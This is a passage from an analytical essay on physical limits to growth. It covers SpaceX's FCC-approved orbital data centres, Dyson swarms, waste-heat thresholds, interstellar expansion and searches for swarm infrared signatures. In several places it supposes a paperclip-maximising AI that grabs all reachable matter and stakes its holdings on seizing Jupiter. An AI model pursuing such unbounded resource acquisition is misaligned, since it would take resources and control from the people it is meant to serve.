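The satellite companies Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems asked the FCC to reject the plan, as did the American Astronomical Society. The astronomers object that the satellites would be larger, brighter and more numerous than existing ones, and would stay visible for longer at night. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted a technical review of launches, re-entries and the combined effect on astronomy. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reports that critics also warned of pollution and harm to wildlife, and that the FCC approved the plan without an environmental review. The FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its authority.

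Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, thinks the plan will fail. In ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), he calls it "a fantasy", partly because a vacuum traps heat much as a thermos does, and there are physical limits to radiating it away. Cooling one satellite looks manageable within those limits. A black surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a flat radiator of about 110 square metres could get rid of 100 kilowatts if it absorbed little heat from the Sun and the Earth. Becker accepts that many smaller satellites could carry enough material between them. His stronger objection is that this would be expensive and difficult, and nobody has yet shown that it would be cheaper than building on the ground.

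Collisions are a more serious problem, because they would affect everyone who uses low Earth orbit. Becker warns that one crash could set off others. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in place, 10,000 dead satellites would remain in orbit, nearly as many as SpaceX operates today. The FCC found the plan consistent with its rules on debris.

### How far this is from a Dyson swarm

SpaceX's satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). If each supplied 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 gigawatts. If their panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, they would need a total panel area of about 290 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Malta. That is nearly 3,000 times Wright's estimate for all the solar panels in Earth orbit in 2023. A complete swarm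 at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have about 10^15 times the area of the satellites' panels.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global consumption. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, only part of which went to AI. In its main forecast, published in April 2025, the agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts.

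| Quantity | Power (watts) | Share of solar luminosity |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2024, on average | 4.7 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^−16 |
| A million satellites at 100 kilowatts each | 10^11 | 3 × 10^−16 |
| World energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^−14 |
| All the sunlight that collectors 1,002 km above the Earth could catch | 2.3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^−10 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | 10^−6 |

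Starmind would therefore barely move humanity up the Kardashev scale, despite being a very large computing project. It would use about as much power as the agency expected all data centres to need in 2030, which would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's version of the scale by about 0.0002. The orbits are also unsuitable for a Dyson swarm, because even collectors that completely enclosed the Earth at the top of the permitted altitude range would catch less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Reaching Type II would require building away from the Earth, where the FCC has authorised nothing.

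Musk's comparison is correct and even modest, since a millionth of the Sun's output is about 20 million times world energy use. But his proposed lunar factories, adding 1,000 terawatts a year, would take 380,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output and nearly 4 billion years to reach 1 percent, even if no satellites ever wore out. Reaching a non-trivial percentage would require factories that build more factories, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. Starting from 100 gigawatts, capacity would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's whole output.

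The agency also found that data centres' electricity use had grown by about 12 percent a year since 2017. At that rate, it would take a little over 50 years for data centres to use as much energy as humanity does now, and about 320 years to match the Sun's whole output. This is not a forecast, because growth from a small base is a poor guide to growth from a large one. But an industry with customers, budgets and regulators has sustained twelve times the growth rate Dyson assumed without a single maximiser driving it.

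### What could hold the growth back

The FCC's decision shows how little of this any one authority controls. The agency reviewed Starmind because its satellites would use radio, though only as a backup. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer at Bond University's Centre for Space, Data, and Cyber Law, told Newsweek that national licensing alone should not settle decisions with global consequences. He wants coordination through two United Nations bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, and possibly new international rules.

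The main existing law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "due regard" for other states' interests. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so no country can declare that it owns Mercury or the orbits around the Sun.

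Lawyers disagree about whether someone can own the material they dig up in space. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract there, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that more than 50 countries have signed since 2020, state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. Supporters compare extraction with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Critics answer that taking the material is appropriation by use. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put such resources under international management, but the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it.

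The fishing comparison works reasonably well for a few tonnes of lunar ice but not for a Dyson swarm, because fish can breed again and a dismantled planet is gone. If a company owns each tonne of Mercury as soon as it leaves the ground, it can end up with the whole planet without claiming it, because the treaty sets no limit on the amount. The treaty also lets states keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch, so a country could fill the best orbits with its own collectors and say that it had appropriated nothing. Other countries could call this occupation, or a failure of due regard, but the treaty provides no court to decide.

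Growth could also make the rules harder to enforce. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that a country with a lead in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a lead widens by itself. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one starts twice as large as the other. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the other has not quite doubled, and the leader is 11 times as large.

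Expanding into space could widen the gap even if growth did not speed up in this way. A country confined to the Earth can use at most the sunlight that the planet absorbs. A rival that captured one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would have about 300,000 times as much. Other countries could prevent this by copying the leader's technology, withholding materials it needs, or threatening its launch sites. These measures all work best early, while the leader still depends on the Earth and others are strong enough to resist.

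The treaty offers little protection if they wait, because any state may leave it on one year's notice. At Binder's growth rate for an automated economy that reinvests everything, the leader's industry would grow by almost 80 percent during that year.

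## What the two end states imply about limits to growth

Physical limits would eventually constrain both a country that outgrew all its rivals and a paperclip maximiser that never had any. These limits range from how much heat the Earth can radiate into space to how many galaxies a probe can reach, and steady growth would move from one limit to the next surprisingly quickly.

### How much heat the Earth can take

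Every use of energy ends in waste heat, which the Earth must eventually radiate into space. When a car burns petrol, for example, nearly all the energy has gone into heating the engine, brakes, tyres and air by the end of the journey. Waste heat hardly matters at present, because humanity's energy use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added to the air contribute about 2.7 watts per square metre of warming. But switching to nuclear fusion, for example, would end the emissions but not the waste heat.

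The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing. Their model balances the heat that the surface gains against the heat it radiates. If the Earth absorbs *F* watts of sunlight per square metre and waste heat adds *Q*, the average surface temperature rises from *T*₀ to

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4)

The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, or 15 °C, and the planet absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of that sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7 K.

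Balbi and Lingam consider two warming thresholds, 6 K and 42 K. In some ecological models, rapid warming of 6 K could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of 42 K would raise the average temperature to about 57 °C, and the Earth could start losing its oceans because water vapour would rise high enough to escape into space. By their formula, energy use would reach the 6 K threshold at about 500 times today's level and the 42 K threshold at about 4,300 times.

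"Waste Heat and Habitability" concludes that growth in energy use of about 1 percent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which it puts at around 1800 for humanity. Starting from today's energy use, its formula gives about 630 years to reach the 6 K threshold and 840 to reach the 42 K one.

Changing the energy source makes little difference. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel all release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels add less, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. But the Earth reflects about 30 percent of its sunlight and a perfectly black panel reflects none, so each watt of solar power adds about 0.3 watts of heat. At 1 percent growth, switching to solar postpones the 6 K threshold by only about 120 years. Perfect panels covering the whole planet would warm it by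 about 27 K, and any further solar power would have to come from space, adding all of its energy as heat. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no heat directly, but Balbi and Lingam consider it an open question whether they could support such growth.

The model is very simple and ignores changes in clouds, ice and the composition of the air. Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100. Their formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula may slightly underestimate warming. Errors of this size barely affect the dates, since even cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay them by only about 230 years at 1 percent growth.

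Another of their results looks wrong. They calculate that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, but their own formula gives about 1.2 for a planet of a Sun-like star. The published figure matches the result of leaving the starlight as a multiple of the Earth's instead of converting it into watts. For the Earth itself, the 42 K threshold corresponds to about 9 × 10^16 watts, or a rating of 1.1.

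A paperclip maximiser doesn't need a habitable planet, but its machines would still overheat eventually. If they could work at 1,000 K, the Earth could radiate about 3 × 10^19 watts, or 1.4 million times today's energy use. At 1 percent growth a year, energy use would reach that limit in about 1,400 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach the limit in 20 years, eight years after passing the 42 K threshold.

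Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a species in this position. It can keep growing and die out, stop growing, or move its energy use into space. They also mention shading the planet to offset more waste heat, but even blocking all sunlight would allow only about 6,000 times today's energy use. Keeping Earth habitable while growth continues therefore requires moving most industry off the planet.

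### How soon growth would reach the Sun's whole output

The Sun produces about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, but our energy use would reach that level after only about 44 doublings. The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from today's level to each limit. The columns for the Earth assume that people use all this energy on Earth and get none of it from sunlight. The last column uses Kardashev's figure for a galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts, and ignores travel time.

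| Growth per year | Earth 6 K warmer | Earth 42 K warmer | Sun's whole output | Galaxy's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 630 years | 840 years | 3,100 years | 5,600 years |
| 2 percent | 310 years | 420 years | 1,500 years | 2,800 years |
| 30 percent | 24 years | 32 years | 120 years | 210 years |
| 100 percent (doubling yearly) | 9 years | 12 years | 44 years | 81 years |

Dyson assumed growth of 1 percent a year. The physicist Thomas Murphy uses a historical rate of tenfold growth per century, about 2.3 percent a year, and calculates that energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years, according to UC San Diego. The 30 percent rate in the table is slightly slower than the growth of Binder's automated economy with consumers, which doubles every 2.2 years.

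The table shows why finding more resources is a weak answer to exponential growth. A limit a thousand times higher allows only ten more doublings, which take 700 years at 1 percent growth and ten years if energy use doubles yearly. Slowing growth helps much more, because halving the growth rate roughly doubles each of the times in the table.

Growth could fall to zero long before energy use reaches any of these limits, so none of these rates is a forecast. A 1975 projection assumed 7 percent growth, which the data of the time seemed to support, but the rate has since fallen to around 2 percent.

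### Why growth cannot stay exponential between the stars

A builder whose energy use doubled every year would need a second Sun one year after completing a Dyson swarm. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is a little over four light years away. By the time a probe travelling at close to the speed of light arrived there, the builder would need the energy of about 20 Suns, and Alpha Centauri's stars together give off only about twice as much light as the Sun.

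After *t* years, an expanding civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The volume of that sphere is proportional to *t*³, so if stars are spread evenly, the civilisation's energy supply can grow at most as the cube of time. Cubic growth has a rate of 3/*t* per year, which falls from 3 percent after a century to 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate every year, so exponentially growing demand for energy would eventually exceed the supply.

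At 1 percent growth a year, the builder would need a second Sun only after 70 years, which leaves enough time to reach one. But if starlight is about as plentiful everywhere as it is near the Sun, within about 2,000 years even 1 percent growth would require expanding faster than light. The actual limit is tighter because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc. Once the expansion had reached the top and bottom of the disc, the supply of starlight would grow only as the square of time. Kardashev's figure of 5,800 years to reach Type III is impossible, because light from here takes more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy.

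### The luminosity limit and the energy in a star's mass

The Kardashev scale tends to treat a civilisation's spatial extent and its energy use as one thing, though either can grow without the other. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) separate them by reinterpreting the scale as a luminosity limit, the most energy a civilisation could get from starlight within a given region of space. They note that no civilisation running on starlight could quite reach this limit, because every energy conversion wastes some energy.

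They estimate the limit as

*E* = 10^13.4 × *R*^1.5

where *E* is the energy available in joules a year and *R* is the radius in metres of the region from which the civilisation can draw resources. They call this a hard limit, but the formula is only a line through conventional values for a planet and for the observable universe, and it fails badly near a star. For a region as wide as the Earth's orbit it gives about 1.5 × 10^30 joules a year. A complete swarm there would catch 1.2 × 10^34, about 8,000 times as much. The idea of a luminosity limit is sound, but around a single star the limit is simply the star's output.

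Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis compare the limit with ten scenarios for Earth's civilisation 1,000 years from now, and all ten fall below it. The table shows five of them.

| Scenario | Energy use (joules a year) | Multiple of today's | Region used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 3 × 10^19 | 0.05 | Earth |
| Golden Age | 8 × 10^20 | 1.3 | Venus to Neptune |
| Wild West | 8 × 10^21 | 13 | Earth to the asteroid belt |
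| Sword of Damocles | 2 × 10^22 | 33 | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 10^25 | 17,000 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

Even in the Deus Ex Machina scenario, where AIs expand into space and energy use grows by 1 percent a year, total use would be less than a billionth of the Sun's output. According to Balbi and Lingam, energy use does not grow in five of the ten scenarios.

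The researchers who made the scenarios combined political, economic, social and technological possibilities, discarded contradictory combinations, and worked out what technology each remaining future would need. In a later paper with a similar title, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) explain that the results are projections of several possible futures, not an attempt to predict the real one. All ten assume that humans survive and remain in the Solar System, and the technology in each exists to meet basic human needs. The scenarios are useful examples of futures without endless exponential growth, but we can learn little from them about a machine with no human needs to meet.

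A civilisation could exceed the luminosity limit by consuming the star itself. Over its 10-billion-year life, the Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light. Vidal has suggested that some known pairs of stars might be living things or machines, which he calls "stellivores". In these pairs, a very dense object, such as a white dwarf or a black hole, pulls matter off its companion, and the matter releases energy as it falls. Astronomers can explain such pairs without assuming any technology is involved, so the suggestion needs evidence of unusual behaviour, such as a pair steering towards its next star.

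Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis also count star lifting as exceeding the limit, but this results from their formula. They estimate that it needs at most about a fifth of the Sun's energy output, so sunlight could power it.

A star's mass sets the final limit on the energy it can supply. Converting the whole Sun into energy would release about 1.8 × 10^47 joules, enough to maintain its present output for 15 trillion years. But a civilisation that started at that output and increased its energy use by 1 percent a year would use up the Sun in about 2,600 years, or in 43 years if it doubled its use every year. These figures are upper limits, because fusing hydrogen into helium releases less than 1 percent of its mass as energy and nobody knows a practical way to convert all of it.

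### How much of the universe a probe could reach

A maximiser that had used up everything nearby could still send probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies it could reach by launching probes directly at them instead of moving from star to star. In their calculation, each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build an industry on arrival. The launchers use the Dyson swarm's whole output, but two thirds of the energy is lost in the swarm and half of the rest during launch.

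| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket used to slow down | Farthest target, in light years | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Fission | 4 billion | 1.2 × 10^8 | 30 minutes |
| 80 percent | Fusion | 7.6 billion | 7.6 × 10^8 | 6 hours |
| 99 percent | Antimatter | 13 billion | 4.1 × 10^9 | 2.3 hours |

Launching the fastest probes, which use antimatter, takes less energy than launching the fusion probes because an antimatter probe weighs only 5 kilograms and a fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a speck of dust is more likely to destroy a probe.

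The calculation depends heavily on the 30-gram machine, which has to work after travelling for billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, but the machine would have to restart an industrial civilisation on an asteroid. With a 500-tonne machine, like the one Freitas designed in 1980, powering the launch would take about 940 to 11,400 years. That is a huge project by human standards, but it would take far less time than the journey.

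The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies are moving away too fast for anything sent now to catch them. Even at almost the speed of light, a probe launched now could reach only those galaxies within about 16 billion light years. The radius of this reachable region shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts a little under one large galaxy a year permanently out of reach. A maximiser would therefore have a reason to launch early, but if it waited a century it would lose fewer than 100 galaxies out of some 4 billion.

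If distance were no obstacle, energy use growing at 1 percent a year would reach the output of all those galaxies in about 7,800 years. But the journeys take billions of years, and going from one galaxy to 4 billion over 10 billion years is an average growth rate of only about 0.0000002 percent a year.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

An AI devoted to computation might gain by gathering resources now and using them much later. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so it falls as the universe cools. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that alien civilisations may be waiting for this reason. They call this waiting aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

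The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K and gets colder as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 3 × 10^−30 K, because the accelerating expansion produces a tiny amount of radiation. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that one joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Because the temperature stops falling, a finite supply of energy can erase only a finite number of bits, and even reversible computers must erase bits to correct errors.

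Waiting makes sense only for an agent that hardly discounts the future. Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilisations might well be such agents, since they would face few dangers and could switch themselves off during the wait. A paperclip maximiser would also be willing to wait, though it would gain only from computation that led to more or longer-lasting paperclips.

The physicist Charles Bennett, the economist Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the calculation contains a mistake. They agree that erasing a bit creates disorder that has to go somewhere. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the background radiation, in which case a colder background helps. But the universe is full of objects that could absorb the disorder instead, such as hot stars next to cold planets.

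On this view, the scarce resource is negentropy, the difference between the disorder something has now and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit, whatever the background temperature. For example, an engine could run between two metal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, each of which needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. The engine could power a device that erases bits and puts the resulting disorder into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 250 K, the device can have erased about 5 × 10^22 bits. The number would be the same if the engine started a trillion years later, provided the blocks were still at 400 K and 100 K.

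Bennett and colleagues find that waiting becomes worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The only difference left is between its own warm matter and the colder background. In their model, matter at 300 K can support about 100 times as many erasures when the background is at 0.03 K as when it is at 3 K. Using each small drop in temperature as it happens yields almost nothing. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but gives only a quarter as many erasures per step, so the total halves.

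They add that the falling temperature is an extra reason to take control of matter early, including matter that seems to have no energy left to extract. A civilisation could build a container around some of the background radiation, even from inert material, and then transfer disorder to that radiation. The argument also applies to any project that uses energy to arrange matter, including making paperclips.

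The rebuttal seems right about the present universe, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised the original argument fairly. It is less certain to hold in the far future, because both sides treat the background radiation as an unlimited sink, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a limited one could invalidate both arguments. In practice, a maximiser has no reason to leave the stars alone while it waits, because their light is escaping into the background and the negentropy lost that way can't be recovered.

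*Exponentials vs the Universe*, a post on LessWrong, treats negentropy as the ultimate limit on growth. Humanity uses about 10^41 units of it a year, in multiples of Boltzmann's constant. Turning the Solar System into a black hole, the most disordered state its matter could reach, would use about 10^77 units, and doing the same to the whole Milky Way would use about 10^101. At 2 percent growth, the first supply would last about 4,000 years and the second, though 10^24 times as large, only about 7,000. Both supplies are also far larger than what a civilisation could usefully consume, since turning all its matter into a black hole would leave it nothing to live in or compute with.

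### Whether limits on energy are limits on the economy

Economists usually measure growth by the value of what people produce, not by the energy they use, so a limit on energy does not automatically limit the economy. The dispute long predates the current interest in AI. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, industry, resources and pollution to argue that growth could not continue for long on a finite planet. The physicist Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, writes that the 1972 report's business-as-usual scenario has the world economy collapsing around 2030, and that mainstream economists fiercely condemned it.

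Dyson swarms don't settle the argument over the 1972 *Limits to Growth* model. The model covers resources and pollution on Earth over roughly a century, and a society could run short of resources long before it built a swarm. Someone who thinks the model was far too pessimistic can still accept that energy use can't keep growing for another 5,000 years.

In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy notes that energy use in the United States has grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650, but that the world economy has grown faster than energy use since 1950. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith accepts Murphy's argument that exponential growth in energy use has to end. The two sides still disagree about how much more value people could get from each joule.

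If energy use stopped growing while the economy kept growing by 2 percent a year, the value produced per joule would have to double every 35 years. After 1,000 years it would be 400 million times today's. This isn't obviously impossible for computing, because an Nvidia B200 uses some 150 million times the Landauer minimum for each calculation. If value rose in line with calculations per joule, closing that gap would allow 2 percent growth for about 950 years. Increasing energy use to the Sun's whole output would allow about 1,500 more. A Dyson swarm running computers at the Landauer minimum would therefore support 2 percent growth for only about 2,500 years, even on the generous assumption that a calculation erases just one bit.

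Whether waste heat limits growth in the next few centuries depends on how innovation works. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) combined a standard model of production with a simple model of waste heat. They found that across a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either never limits the economy or does so within a few hundred years. Slower population growth delays the limit because fewer people use energy, but faster population growth can also delay it because more people have more ideas for using energy efficiently. The results vary so much with the assumptions that the model is better evidence of how little anyone knows than of either outcome. In the model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, growth can continue indefinitely only if people do something about the heat.

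Efficiency alone looks much less promising over many thousands of years. In *This Can't Go On*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky calculates that 2 percent growth for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size within 250 years. Karnofsky concludes that today's growth has to give way to stagnation, collapse, or a short burst of much faster growth that soon reaches the limits.

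Some readers replied that value need not depend on the amount of matter. People already pay far more for a great painting than for the same weight of paint, and creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argues more technically that physics limits how many different states a region of space can be in, but not how much anyone values each of them.

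Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, grants that this is possible in theory but tries to show how strange it would be. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

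Karnofsky also argues that if an experience were worth 10^71 times the world economy, it would make sense to give up everything the world produces in a year for a one in 10^71 chance of having it. A linear paperclip maximiser is indifferent to risk in the same way, so it would stake nearly all its paperclips on a tiny chance of seizing Jupiter. Few people value anything like this, so Karnofsky's examples are persuasive about human beings but much less so about minds with very different preferences.

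Value might have a limit of its own. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *Limits to Value*, argue that the reachable universe is finite in size and possibilities. According to *The Upper Limit of Value*, a post announcing the paper, they distinguish a fairly restrictive limit on economic growth from a far larger but still finite limit on value more broadly. The larger limit comes from the physics of information and the ability of physical beings to value outcomes. A mind made of finitely many parts can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so one of them must be the best it could ever recognise. This rules out infinite growth in value, but the limit could be so high that we can infer nothing from it about the next 10,000 years.

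A paperclip maximiser's utility function fixes what a paperclip is worth, so it couldn't overcome its limits by finding more value in the same matter. Once it had turned everything within reach into paperclips, it could raise its score only by preserving them, and its energy use would fall to what guarding and repairing them required.

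## What the absence of visible Dyson swarms suggests

Many stars in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Sun. If technological species or their machines usually kept growing until they reached physical limits, some should have reached them long ago, and their swarms would be turning starlight into infrared light. Astronomers have looked for that light around millions of stars and in about 100,000 galaxies, but have not confirmed any Dyson swarms.

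### Why a swarm would be hard to hide

If a swarm at 300 K caught a tenth of the light of a star like the Sun, the star would look only 10 percent fainter in visible light, which is easy to miss. But the star emits very little infrared light at 12 microns, so the swarm would outshine it at that wavelength by more than 60 to 1.

The builders can't switch this glow off, because a swarm has to give off as much energy as it absorbs. Making the swarm colder only moves the glow to longer wavelengths. A complete swarm around the Sun would have to be about 170 times as far out as the Earth to run at 30 K. It would need about 30,000 times the area of a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, and it would still radiate the Sun's whole output. The builders could aim the heat away from one set of observers, but that would make the glow stronger in other directions. *Projections of Earth's technosphere*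 mentions neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, as another way to get rid of waste energy, but nobody knows how to turn ordinary heat into neutrinos.

A search for waste heat needs few assumptions about aliens. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) assume only that energy is conserved, that the laws of thermodynamics hold and that nothing travels much faster than light. However, natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, which makes the search difficult.

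### Searches of stars and galaxies

Richard Carrigan, a retired Fermilab physicist, searched for Dyson swarms in data from IRAS, a satellite that surveyed the sky in 1983. He examined the spectra of about 11,000 of its roughly 250,000 infrared sources, looking for the smooth glow of a plain warm surface at 100 to 600 K. According to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), he found 17 weak candidates. The search could have detected a swarm around a Sun-like star out to about 1,000 light years, a region with about a million such stars. The most swarm-like object had a nearly featureless spectrum at 376 K, but Carrigan concluded that it was probably a distant red giant, an old, swollen star.

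Other astronomers looked for whole galaxies full of swarms, because a civilisation able to enclose a star could probably also travel to others. Humanity has made more progress towards reaching another star than towards enclosing its own. Its most distant probes have covered about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star, while its solar panels cover about one part in 10^17 of the area needed to enclose the Sun.

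In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues studied about 100,000 galaxies that appeared as more than points of light in images from WISE, a satellite about 1,000 times as sensitive as IRAS. They removed false detections, inspected images of nearly 76,000 objects, and catalogued the 563 reddest. No galaxy in the survey could be converting more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half of it. These included Arp 220, a well-known pair of dusty, merging galaxies.

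Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, returned to single stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) built 220,745 models of how 265 ordinary stars would look with partial swarms of various sizes and temperatures. They compared real stars with these models and discarded the stars whose appearance had a likely natural explanation.

| Filter | Stars left |
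|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years | 5 million |
| WISE detected them at 12 and 22 microns | 320,000 |
| Brightness closely matches a model | 11,000 |
| Not in a dust cloud, and no other sign of a natural cause | about 5,000 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

The seven remaining stars, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, dim and red. To explain their extra infrared light, a swarm would have to catch 3 to 16 percent of each star's output and be at about 100 to 275 K. Discs of dust can produce a similar glow, but astronomers have rarely found them around M dwarfs, and have found none this bright around M dwarfs of this age.

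### What became of the seven candidates

The excess infrared light probably comes from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. At 22 microns, WISE can't separate objects less than about 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A dusty galaxy that is faint in visible light but bright in the infrared would therefore blend with the star and look like waste heat from a Dyson swarm.

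The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images, observed D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that a galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star, billions of light years behind it. At 15 microns, the star supplies only about 2 percent of D's light and 10 percent of E's. A swarm around either star would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small for the telescope to separate from the star.

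For G, the evidence is a set of detailed radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025), which show a galaxy with an active black hole more than 5 arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) searched older surveys for evidence about the other candidates.

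| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source almost exactly in line with the star | Suggestive |
| B | Radio source 3 arcseconds away, where the infrared glow is centred | Strong |
| C | Probable galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, close to the centre of the glow | Strong |
| D | Galaxy in Webb images | Confirmed |
| E | Galaxy in Webb images | Confirmed |
| F | None found in older surveys | Weak |
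| G | Active galaxy in radio images | Confirmed |

The lack of direct evidence for a galaxy behind candidate F means little, because Ren and colleagues had also rated the evidence for D and E as weak, and the Webb telescope later revealed a galaxy behind each. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that all seven candidates are otherwise normal M dwarfs, and they now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for the whole group.

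Suazo and colleagues had expected such alignments to account for only about two stars. They estimated how often a suitable galaxy would lie behind a star by chance, then applied that rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had clearly detected at both wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding to their light, as Zackrisson and colleagues point out. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues also consider that number unrealistic, because other filters would have caught many of these galaxies. There may plausibly be enough faint dusty galaxies to explain all seven candidates, but this is unproven because nobody has yet counted the faintest ones.

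### What the searches rule out

The galaxy survey gives the strongest result. If its 100,000 galaxies are typical, a standard statistical rule implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 33,000 galaxies convert more than 85 percent of their starlight into waste heat. Conversion of a smaller share of starlight is harder to rule out. Griffith and colleagues could detect waste heat amounting to a few percent of the starlight in a galaxy without dust, but in a dusty spiral the same amount could easily be mistaken for natural infrared light.

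The limits on single swarms are much looser. In an earlier study of more than 100 million stars, Project Hephaistos found that at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial swarm, and this limit applies only to the swarms that are easiest to detect. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain a million swarms.

These limits apply to a product of three numbers: how often technological species arise, how often they or their machines expand without limit, and how often we could see the result. If every galaxy has produced one technological species, at most one species in 33,000 can have filled its galaxy with warm swarms. If only one galaxy in a million has produced one, all of those species could have filled their galaxies. We can't tell which case is true from the searches alone, so each explanation for the absence of visible swarms needs other evidence.

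### If technological life is rare

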